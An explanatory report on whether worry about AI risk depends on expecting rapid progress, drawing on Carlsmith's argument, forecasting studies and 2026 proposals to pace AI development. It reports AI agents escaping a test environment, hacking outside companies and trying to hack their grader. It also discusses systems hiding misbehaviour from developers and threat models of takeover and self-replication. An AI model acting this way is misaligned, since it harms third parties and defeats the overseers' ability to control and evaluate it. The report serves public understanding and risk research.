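# Does concern about AI risk depend on expecting rapid progress, and does hype mean the risk is small?

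## The question, the terms and four possible positions

AI risk is the harm that artificial intelligence may do, now or later. The term covers bad medical advice, fraud, lost jobs, new weapons and, at the extreme, people losing control of systems more capable than themselves. Researchers, company founders and politicians disagree widely about how large the risk is. In public, they often argue that AI is dangerous because it is improving fast, or that it is not dangerous because it is overhyped.

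People do reason this way, though they rarely put it so bluntly. In November 2026 the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström responded to an interview with Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and used to run AI safety at a US government institute. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) described "shortening my timelines again" (a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of ability) and found the situation grim. Most of his bad news is about dates, though he also worries that weak security at the AI companies would make a runaway project hard to stop.

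David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, reasoned in the opposite direction in August 2025. In a statement reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he said "The Doomer narratives were wrong". He said those narratives assumed a rapid take-off in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and soon has godlike intelligence. Instead, he argued, the leading models were clustering around similar test scores and the companies kept overtaking one another. Sacks did not call AI a fraud, and he acknowledged that it was improving strongly. But he drew an optimistic conclusion about danger from the pace and pattern of progress, and Fortune (2025) quoted him calling the situation "Goldilocks".

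Inferring danger from rapid progress assumes that people learn to control AI more slowly than they learn to build it. Inferring safety from hype assumes that only a machine far more capable than today's could do grave harm. Both assumptions may be right, but each needs its own evidence, and some people reject one or the other. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI would kill us all, think the pace hardly matters. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes their comparison with captive dragons, which roast their keepers once they are grown, however long that takes. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the claims made for AI, rejects the second assumption. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), he worries about present machines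 because they are too unreliable for the power that people are giving them.

### Four positions

If the claim about speed and the claim about danger can vary independently, four positions are possible, and each has a serious defender. Christiano, who helped to invent a widely used method of training AI on human feedback, expects both speed and danger, as he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview that alarmed Häggström (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work across the economy, expect the speed but not the danger, and wrote their essay as a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor describe a slower and calmer future in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April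 2025. Marcus has doubts about the technology but also fears what it will do.

| | Grave danger | Manageable danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Very capable AI, perhaps soon** | Paul Christiano: unless developers slow down, there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, and people may be unable to control it. | The founders of Mechanize: developers can make AI safer as engineers made cars and planes safer, by releasing versions, watching for faults and fixing them. |
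| **Slow change, or inflated promises** | Gary Marcus: the systems are too unreliable to trust, yet companies are connecting them to the internet and to things that matter. | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor: AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and people can keep control of it as a tool. |

Some views fit these positions only loosely. The Mechanize essay gives no date for advanced AI, but Mechanize's founders belong in the top row because they accept that AI systems will become powerful enough to resist control in some circumstances. Their argument also requires that progress not be instantaneous, since an AI that went suddenly from harmless to unstoppable would leave no time to fix faults.

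The bottom row holds two kinds of doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor use "slow" to describe how society adopts AI, and they take care to separate this from disappointment with any particular model. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that readers who moved towards their thesis because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing had possibly not understood it. Marcus's doubts are about the machines themselves, but Marcus (2026) still presumes, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, that superintelligence will come eventually.

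The two people in the left-hand column also fear different things. Christiano fears that AI systems will take over. Marcus thinks extinction is unlikely and worries about AI-made pathogens, wars started or worsened by disinformation, and attacks on critical infrastructure.

So people who expect a great deal from AI disagree about its danger, as do people who think others expect too much. People who are optimistic about the risk also have different reasons. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show, and grouped those that relied on the same mechanism. Ten speakers were optimistic about existential risk because they saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Another group of arguments was that AI is designed by people rather than shaped by evolution, and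 so lacks the drives that would lead it to harm anyone. Rapid progress would weaken the argument about the near term but would not affect the argument about drives.

### The terms

An AI system's capability is what it can do when someone tests it. Researchers often test with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so they can compare systems with each other or across years. People who call AI progress fast often rely on benchmark scores. A high score does not show how many people use a system or what they gain from it. In the slide deck *AI as Normal Technology*, which shares its title with the essay, Narayanan says that evaluating a model does not tell us whether products are useful. The slides follow a technology from invention through innovation to diffusion. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are an invention. A product built on one, such as a code editor,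 is an innovation. Diffusion begins when individuals use AI to make simple apps for themselves.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use by people, firms and governments, and it can trail invention by decades. Timothy B. Lee retold the standard example, from the economist Paul David, in his newsletter Understanding AI in October 2025. Electric motors went on sale in the 1880s, but factories did not use them widely until the 1920s. Old factories drove all their machines from one giant shaft connected to a steam engine. To benefit from electricity, owners had to rearrange their factories around a separate motor at each workstation, and each industry took years of trial and error to learn how.

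Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most mental work, but definitions vary. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) defined AGI for the 111 AI experts surveyed as systems "better at STEM research than the best human scientists". A system could do most office work well and still not meet that definition. Two people can therefore give different dates for AGI even if they agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030.

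Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in every relevant field. In the interview with Patel, Christiano goes further and describes systems that humans would have very little chance of competing with and could hardly control. Anyone who accepts a date for superintelligence in this sense has therefore already accepted part of the case for alarm. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, call the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

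Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. Some definitions are stricter. Field's glossary defines it as the challenge of ensuring that AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests. A system that faithfully served a criminal would meet the first definition but not Field's.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. People in the field often express their fear of one as P(doom), the probability that AI will cause it. According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, the term began in the late 2000s as an inside joke among the rationalists, an online community devoted to clear reasoning. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates that include 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 20% from Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, and notes that others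 are close to zero. These estimates are hard to compare, because "doom" may mean extinction, existential catastrophe more broadly, or a permanent loss of human power, and many of the experts give no time period. Christiano writes about takeover, meaning that AI systems "call the shots" and nobody can stop them. This could count as doom even if everyone survived.

Some forecasting studies put the same questions to superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly about geopolitics. They tend to know less about AI than the people who build it.

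### What it would mean for speed to "drive" concern

The claim that expecting rapid progress drives the fear of AI may be about the reasons that worried people give. Christiano gives speed as a reason. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, quoted at length in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he called the field's trajectory over the previous three to six months "extremely alarming". Stated reasons are easy to collect, but they may not be what produced the belief. Koçak and colleagues caution that the reasoning they extracted from the podcast is what speakers expressed, which need not match the private reasoning behind an opinion.

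"Drive" can also be meant statistically. A belief predicts concern if knowing that someone holds it helps you guess how worried they are. Field's survey asked experts how well they knew scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than humans. Among those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Worried people may be more likely to read about scalable oversight, so this difference doesn't show that learning about it makes people worry. The sample was also small, about one in ten of those invited replied, and most of its safety researchers came through a single fellowship programme.

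Field also reports, from the same data, that "timeline preferences" correlate strongly with how seriously experts take AI risk. These preferences are about when experts think we *should* build AGI, not when they expect it to arrive. The correlation therefore links worry to wanting delay, but doesn't show whether worry is related to expecting rapid progress.

In the most demanding sense, dependence is causal: if people stopped expecting rapid progress, they would stop being concerned. Testing this would require watching people change their minds about speed, or at least asking what they would think if AI turned out to be slow. Yudkowsky and Soares have more or less answered that question with their dragon example, which implies that their concern would survive. Christiano's would probably shrink without disappearing. He told the Toronto audience that a takeover within three years was "something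 like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes governments will slow development, but thinks the risk is exceptionally high even if they do. His answer only partly addresses the causal question, because a deliberate slowdown is different from finding out that the technology was slow all along.

A person's concern can depend on expecting rapid progress in one of the three senses but not in the others. For example, someone may cite last month's benchmark results when asked about the danger of AI, but hold views on machine motives from which we could have predicted the worry just as well, and stay worried if progress stalled for five years.

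### Where the argument takes place

People worried about AI risk publish and debate much of their thinking on a few websites, chiefly LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum. Opponents call them doomers. Lee's newsletter uses "AGI-pilled" for an overlapping group who expect human-level AI soon and enormous changes after it. Lee met many of the AGI-pilled at a conference in Berkeley in 2025, including Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches human level and then rapidly improves itself.

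Accelerationists want superintelligence as soon as possible. Internet of Bugs' *AI Doomer Doublethink*, a sceptic's essay from early 2026, describes them unflatteringly as a mixture of true believers and people who stand to gain financially. Technology investors make a related case in more ordinary political language. Horowitz, Andreessen and colleagues (2026) argued in *Replay 2025*, a conversation with Sacks, that America's long-term advantage depends on letting builders build.

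The academic sceptics argue in public as well as in papers and books. Narayanan was still defending the normal technology view in October 2026, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). Critics of the technology industry start instead from who profits and who gets hurt. Ed Zitron, a writer, has built a following by arguing that OpenAI will never turn a profit. The Internet of Bugs essay questions whether superintelligence is near and argues that society should first deal with the harm AI is doing now, such as fake nude images, invented court cases and faulty facial recognition. Some of these critics also criticise the academics. Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, objected to Narayanan and Kapoor's choice of words in a November 2026 talk, and her *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026) rejects both the label and the hype.

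These groups read one another's work. A user who liked the Mechanize essay reposted it in full on the Effective Altruism Forum, even though Barnett and colleagues compare Yudkowsky and Soares's methods to theology. One commenter replied that years earlier Yudkowsky had anticipated the essay's central complaint, that his side offers no empirical evidence.

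## How rapid capability growth is supposed to create danger

People who say that AI is growing rapidly may mean that it will become extremely capable, that it will do so soon, or that the final gains will come very fast. Any of these can be true without the others. AI research might stall for twenty years and then go from human level to superintelligence in six months. Or AI might outdo human scientists in 2028 but take another thirty years to become something people couldn't control. AI reaches the same level in both cases, but in the second, people have decades of experience with very capable systems before the dangerous ones exist.

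Researchers usually discuss pace under the name "take-off". In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) uses the word for the transition from AI somewhat better than today's to AI that is much more capable and riskier. A take-off may be fast, discontinuous (faster than expected from past trends) or concentrated (leaving one group far ahead of everyone else). It may also involve an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the development of AI, or recursive self-improvement, in which one system keeps improving itself. A take-off could be fast without being discontinuous or concentrated if AI improved quickly but in line with earlier trends, and several companies stayed level with one another.

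Carlsmith thinks that serious risk can arise without any of these, though each can make an important difference. He has met people who assumed that AI could cause an existential catastrophe only through some combination of them.

### The argument, premise by premise

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. The worry is that such a system would seek money, computers and influence because these help with almost any goal. Unlike a melted-down nuclear plant, it would then resist people who tried to stop it.

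The probabilities in the table are Carlsmith's, and each is conditional on the earlier premises being true. The right-hand column, added for this report, shows where level, date or pace matters.

| Premise | Probability | Where growth comes in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can build such systems at a price they can afford. | 65% | Level and date |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | Level, since the systems must be useful |
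| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that look attractive to use. | 40% | Not in the wording, though a fast pace leaves less time to learn how |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | Pace, since early failures serve as warnings |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | Level and pace |
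| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | None |

Only the first premise depends directly on a date, and Carlsmith chose 2070 mainly so that readers would expect that they or their children would live to see whether he was right. He notes that the main arguments don't depend on when people build the systems. The level of capability matters throughout the argument, because a system that people could easily outwit could not disempower them. None of the premises is about the pace of progress, though pace affects how likely several of them are.

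Someone who accepts even the most aggressive forecast of AI progress has therefore granted premise 1 and perhaps premise 2. The remaining premises concern what the systems will try to do and how people will respond, and philosophers dispute them on grounds unrelated to speed. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the case for existential risk rests on a strong version of the "instrumental convergence thesis", the idea that agents with very different goals would all find power useful. The paper concludes that the leading defences of the thesis do not establish a version that strong. If that is right, no capability benchmark result can repair the argument, because the gap concerns what a system would try to do.

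### What certainty about arrival does to the estimate

Multiplying the six probabilities gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. Carlsmith said he might add a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit all the premises.

If a reader becomes certain that AI of this kind will arrive by 2070, and nothing else changes, premise 1 rises from 65% to 100% and the product rises by less than three percentage points, to about 8%. On these numbers, two people could disagree completely about whether powerful AI will arrive by 2070, and most of their disagreement about doom could still come from premises 3, 4 and 5.

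This calculation understates the importance of speed because it counts speed only in premise 1. The later probabilities are conditional, and they also depend on how premise 1 comes true. Engineers who first meet these systems in 2069, after forty years of practice with slightly weaker ones, would have more experience to draw on than engineers who meet them next year after a sudden leap. Carlsmith also connects speed to the later premises. He doubts premise 4 partly because he expects people to see a good number of smaller failures before any trillion-dollar one, and he is less sure of premise 5 if the take-off is slow.

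As a hypothetical example, if arrival is still certain and a very fast take-off raises premises 3, 4 and 5 to 60%, 80% and 60%, the total is about 22%. If a slow take-off instead leaves premise 3 at 40% but lowers premises 4 and 5 to 50% and 25%, the total is 3.8%. That is lower than the original estimate, even though powerful AI is now sure to come. Pace can therefore matter more than arrival if it changes the later premises by this much.

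Carlsmith's original estimate was fragile. Using low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He published only the new total, but he had probably become more pessimistic about what happens after powerful AI arrives, as well as about when it arrives. If the later premises keep their original values, treating its arrival as certain raises the estimate only to 7.9%, and adding his extra point or two still leaves it just short of 10%.

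### How pace adds risk

The simplest reason to fear a fast pace is that it leaves less time to find and fix alignment failures. Carlsmith calls early failures in weak systems "warning shots". His examples from 2021 include AI agents that break out of contained environments, gain access to resources without permission and tamper with how people reward them. OpenAI reported an incident much like this on 21 July 2026. Its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents had also tried to hack the "grader" marking their work.

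Warnings in which nobody is hurt are most useful when they come early, since researchers then have years to understand them. Early warnings also matter because a more capable system can better predict which misbehaviour people will notice. Carlsmith points out that penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies its developers would catch. Visible failures could then become rarer without any improvement in the system's underlying goals. If progress is fast, there may be only a short period in which systems are capable enough to be informative but too weak to hide their faults.

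Institutions adapt slowly too. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares politics to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. AI models, meanwhile, took four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. The aftermath of the OpenAI incident gives some idea of this mismatch in speed. In September, Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The White House then issued an accord that recommended putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei's outline of possible legislation followed on 30 November and was still far from becoming law.

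A slower pace would give governments more time, but they would have to use it. Carlsmith recalls that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and governments discussed it at the highest levels from the late 1960s, yet emissions remain a problem. But societies sometimes hold a technology back when it frightens them enough. He mentions that nuclear accidents led several countries to cut back on nuclear power, and that people have chosen not to clone humans.

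Competition between developers can use up the time available for safety work. A company that would otherwise take more care may cut corners to keep its position. Its rivals then do the same, and in Carlsmith's account the pressure grows until everyone has to accept more risk or drop out. Faster progress makes this worse because the same lead in time gives a larger advantage in ability. If some measure of ability doubles every year, a three-month lead puts a company about 19% above its rival on that measure. If it doubles every three months, the same lead gives the company twice its rival's ability.

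Still, racing doesn't have to end in disaster. Drug companies also gain from being first, but regulation, legal liability and market pressure have mostly kept them from abandoning safety, and Carlsmith treats it as an open question whether AI will go the same way. He worries that people would be tempted to use a system that was useful but untrustworthy, which would be true at any pace of progress. He imagines scientists who breed chimpanzees much cleverer than humans and can get them to design vaccines or plan election campaigns in exchange for food. Even if everyone knew that the chimpanzees might seize power, people who refused their help would lose elections and fall behind in business.

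### AI that speeds up AI research

The classic argument for expecting rapid progress comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good imagined a machine that surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

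Good's conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone, because a machine that can design a better machine might need longer and longer for each improvement. If AI's research ability takes 12 months to double the first time, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the total is 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 months and so on. That sum never reaches 24 months, so ability would shoot up during the second year until some physical limit stopped it. But if discoveries get harder to find, and each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, the doublings take 12, 18, 27 and 40.5 months, and progress slows down even though AI is doing the research. Carlsmith makes the general point that feedback loops can peter out, and that anyone who predicts an explosion has to explain why this one won't.

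In the current version of the argument, progress speeds up before anyone builds an ultraintelligent machine, because large numbers of ordinary AI agents write code and run experiments inside AI companies, and each new model makes the next a little quicker to develop. This differs from ordinary automation, in which a robot that takes over one factory task raises output once. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) explains that the logic of gradual replacement no longer holds if AI is also used in research. The paper says that electricity supply, cooling and limits to the shrinking of chips could slow progress, but assumes that enough investment can get round them.

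By September 2026 Amodei thought the loop had started. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He feared that, left unchecked, the loop could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems it produced, but he did not say it was already out of control.

### Would a distant date remove the worry?

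Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has a thought experiment that does not assume that advanced AI will arrive soon. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, a superior alien civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in thirty to fifty years, and humanity replies with an out-of-office message.

Most people can see that the reply is absurd, however confident they are about the thirty years. So concern doesn't require an early date, provided that the visitors will be powerful enough and may want things that conflict with what we want. But the story doesn't show that pace is unimportant, because Russell's aliens arrive all at once and at full strength. If they instead landed as infants, a few each year, and took fifty years to grow up, people would have decades to learn what the aliens want and how to live with them. Many of us would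 then worry less, though perhaps not much less.

Russell also assumes in his story that the visitors have purposes of their own, which is the part of the case for AI risk that critics most dispute. Developers choose much of what goes into an AI system, whereas nobody on Earth helped make the aliens. Carlsmith raises this difficulty about a related comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate humans now control but who did nothing to steer human evolution.

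One objection is that people can solve distant problems later, when researchers will have better tools and the actual systems to study. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research group, said in 2015 that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Even Amodei accepts a similar argument about the recent past. He thinks slowing AI down made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because the models then could hardly act as agents or deceive anyone. Studying their alignment risks would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

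Russell answers that the right time to start depends on how long the work will take as well as how far away the danger is. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work. With AI, the date is uncertain and failure may be irreversible. Growiec and Prettner argue that once AI has taken control, people can no longer interfere with it, so they must get alignment right beforehand and can't rely on trial and error. Amodei also thinks there is no longer an excuse to wait, since current models offer an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong.

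The strength of the objection depends largely on how fast AI progresses. Researchers lose little by waiting for informative systems if those arrive twenty years before dangerous ones, but a gap of one year would leave hardly any time to do the work. Paul Christiano's position shows how far postponement can go. As Patel summarises it, he thinks no single current approach has a better than 50% chance of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find the solution during the intelligence explosion.

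### Pace in the warnings of 2026

Christiano's Hinton Lectures combine all three meanings of rapid growth. The level of capability he describes is AI that nobody, not even a president, could stop. Wells quotes him on the date as seeing "meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months", although much of the risk lies further out. His evidence is partly about pace. He said the previous few months had brought roughly what he would expect shortly before something really bad happened.

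He told Patel that the risk of a takeover within the next year was nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, his one-in-three chance of superintelligence arriving within the year implies that superintelligence built at that speed would take over more than 30% of the time. Carlsmith's original numbers give a comparable figure of about 8% for humanity losing power once the relevant kind of AI is possible. The comparison is rough because the two men are describing different levels of AI. But an earlier date cannot explain the gap, because both figures assume that the AI arrives.

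Christiano is pessimistic partly because of the pace of AI progress. He fears that slowing down in the middle of an intelligence explosion would have serious downsides, because AI companies guard their secrets too poorly. If a company built a dangerous system and held it back, someone might steal it. He therefore wants the companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their research and their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone would need to run a copy.

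Many people inside those companies want at least the means to slow down. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 of them published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Willison (2026) reported a later count of 1,324 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

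*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the letter's signatories wanted the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary, but were not asking for one yet. OpenAI backed the letter in a statement reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, saying it believed that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Axios quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that developers might have to go slower to allow "enough time for society to harden" around new capabilities, a reason that has more to do with institutions than with alignment.

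Amodei went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls for laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could grow over time. The company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

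All of this is aimed at the pace of AI development. Amodei still considers stopping it both infeasible and undesirable, and he expects AI to surpass humans in one field after another. He compares the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from accelerating out of control.

Amodei's proposed waiting period may slow progress only a little. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the proposal in a take-off model built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In that model, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect was small because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Four months is much less than the extra year or two that Amodei wrote in September could greatly reduce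 the risk.

Olle Häggström thinks slowing down is the wrong remedy. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is, and Amodei's September plan to slowing down to 50. After the promise of a 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He wants the driver to stop the car, because the edge stands for a level of capability that is just as dangerous to reach slowly. Amodei is betting that at a lower speed the people in the car could see the edge in time.

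## Do beliefs about the speed of AI explain who is worried?

If people worry about AI because they expect it to progress quickly, those who agree about when advances will come should mostly agree about the risk. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies how people make predictions, ran a study that comes close to testing this. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical about the danger and 11 who were concerned about it. They spent eight weeks looking together for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Psychologists call this an adversarial collaboration.

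In 2022 the institute had already run a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group substantially changed the other's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had never been properly exposed to the arguments for AI risk.

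Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to rule that out in a new study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They gave the sceptics background reading and question sessions with AI risk experts, and put each participant on a video call with an opponent every two weeks. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

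By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but they still disagreed. The sceptics' median forecast of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The highest final forecast among the sceptics (2%) was still below the lowest in the concerned group (2.4%). Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, rather than because of the sceptics' arguments. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

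The study counted an event as an existential catastrophe only if humanity went extinct or if, for at least a million years, its population stayed below one million or its yearly output stayed below $1 trillion. Under this strict definition, a permanent AI dictatorship over a few billion people would not count.

### Agreement about powerful AI

The sceptics were about as confident as the concerned participants that someone would develop "powerful AI" by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. The study defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

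Dividing each group's forecast of catastrophe by its forecast of powerful AI gives a rough idea of how dangerous each group thinks such AI would be once it exists:

Concerned: 20% ÷ 0.88 ≈ 23%

Sceptics: 0.12% ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.13%

When each group's risk estimate is divided by its probability that powerful AI arrives this century, the concerned group's figure is about 170 times the sceptical group's. Without the division, the ratio is about 167. Beliefs about whether powerful AI will arrive this century therefore explain none of the gap between the groups. They agree about the first of Carlsmith's six premises and disagree about the later ones.

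The calculation is crude. It combines medians from separate questions, and the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. It assumes that AI can cause an existential catastrophe only after it becomes powerful in the study's sense. It also doesn't account for when in the century powerful AI arrives, although a system built in 2035 would have 60 more years to cause a catastrophe before the 2100 deadline than one built in 2095. The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so we can infer little from the ratio about experts in general.

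Ratios between very small probabilities are also unreliable, because the estimates can depend heavily on the form of the question. In an earlier survey by the institute, respondents asked for a percentage put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5%. When the question called for odds in the form "one in X" and included examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, the median answer was one in 15 million.

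### What could change their minds by 2030

Perhaps the groups disagreed about nearer events, and news about the pace of AI would bring their views closer. Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider a catastrophe by 2100 if it happened. From these answers, the researchers calculated how likely each person would consider a catastrophe if the event did not happen.

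Several of the questions are about how fast AI will progress. The table gives each group's median estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and the last column shows the concerned group's median divided by the sceptical group's.

| Event, by 2030 unless stated | Concerned: if it happens / if not | Sceptics: if it happens / if not | Ratio if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computing power needed for top performance in a major area of AI falls 100-fold within a month | 32% / 23% | 0.30% / 0.10% | 107 |
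| An AI, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI software | 30% / 21% | 0.21% / 0.10% | 143 |
| The US economy grows by an average of 4% a year or more from 2023 | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 250 |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 10% / 26% | 0.05% / 0.11% | 200 |
| International agreements enforce a pause in AI research of at least six months | 9% / 22% | 0.09% / 0.10% | 100 |
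| World output grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 26% / 20% | 0.50% / 0.10% | 52 |

Speed matters to both groups. Both treated a 100-fold efficiency gain in a month as a sign that AI was improving itself, and such a gain would triple the median sceptic's forecast. A collapse in investment would more than halve both groups' forecasts. This supports the common-sense view that people who expect slower AI will worry less about the next few decades. But the sceptics' forecast would rise to only 0.3%, and the concerned group's would still be 10% after a collapse in investment. None of these events would bring the two medians within a factor of 50 of each other.

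The concerned group would be more reassured by progress on alignment than by a slowdown. If by 2030 there were a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work, the concerned group's median forecast would fall to 2%. The sceptics' forecast would not change. Part of the difference may be that the sceptics didn't trust the experts who would judge whether the solution met this condition, since the concerned side chose them.

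Participants also disagreed about what rapid economic growth would mean for the risk. Ten of the 22 thought a year of 15% growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. One concerned participant reasoned that people who had lived through such a year would probably have built AGI without dying of it, which would be good news. Others thought that AI useful enough to produce such growth would soon be dangerous.

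These answers are rough, because participants spent only about ten minutes on most questions. One question asked how the risk of existential catastrophe would change after two disasters in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. In ten minutes, the median concerned participant said the risk would rise to 37%. When the researchers asked almost the same question again and suggested spending an hour on it, the answer was 17%, lower than the group's forecast without any disasters. People also misjudge how they will react to news. Concerned participants often expected new policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but several lowered those forecasts during the study because of growing attention from politicians.

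The question that did most to narrow the disagreement between concerned participants and sceptics was about dangerous behaviour rather than speed. It was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the wild. An escape like the one from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 would not by itself meet this condition. The median concerned participant gave such a finding a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

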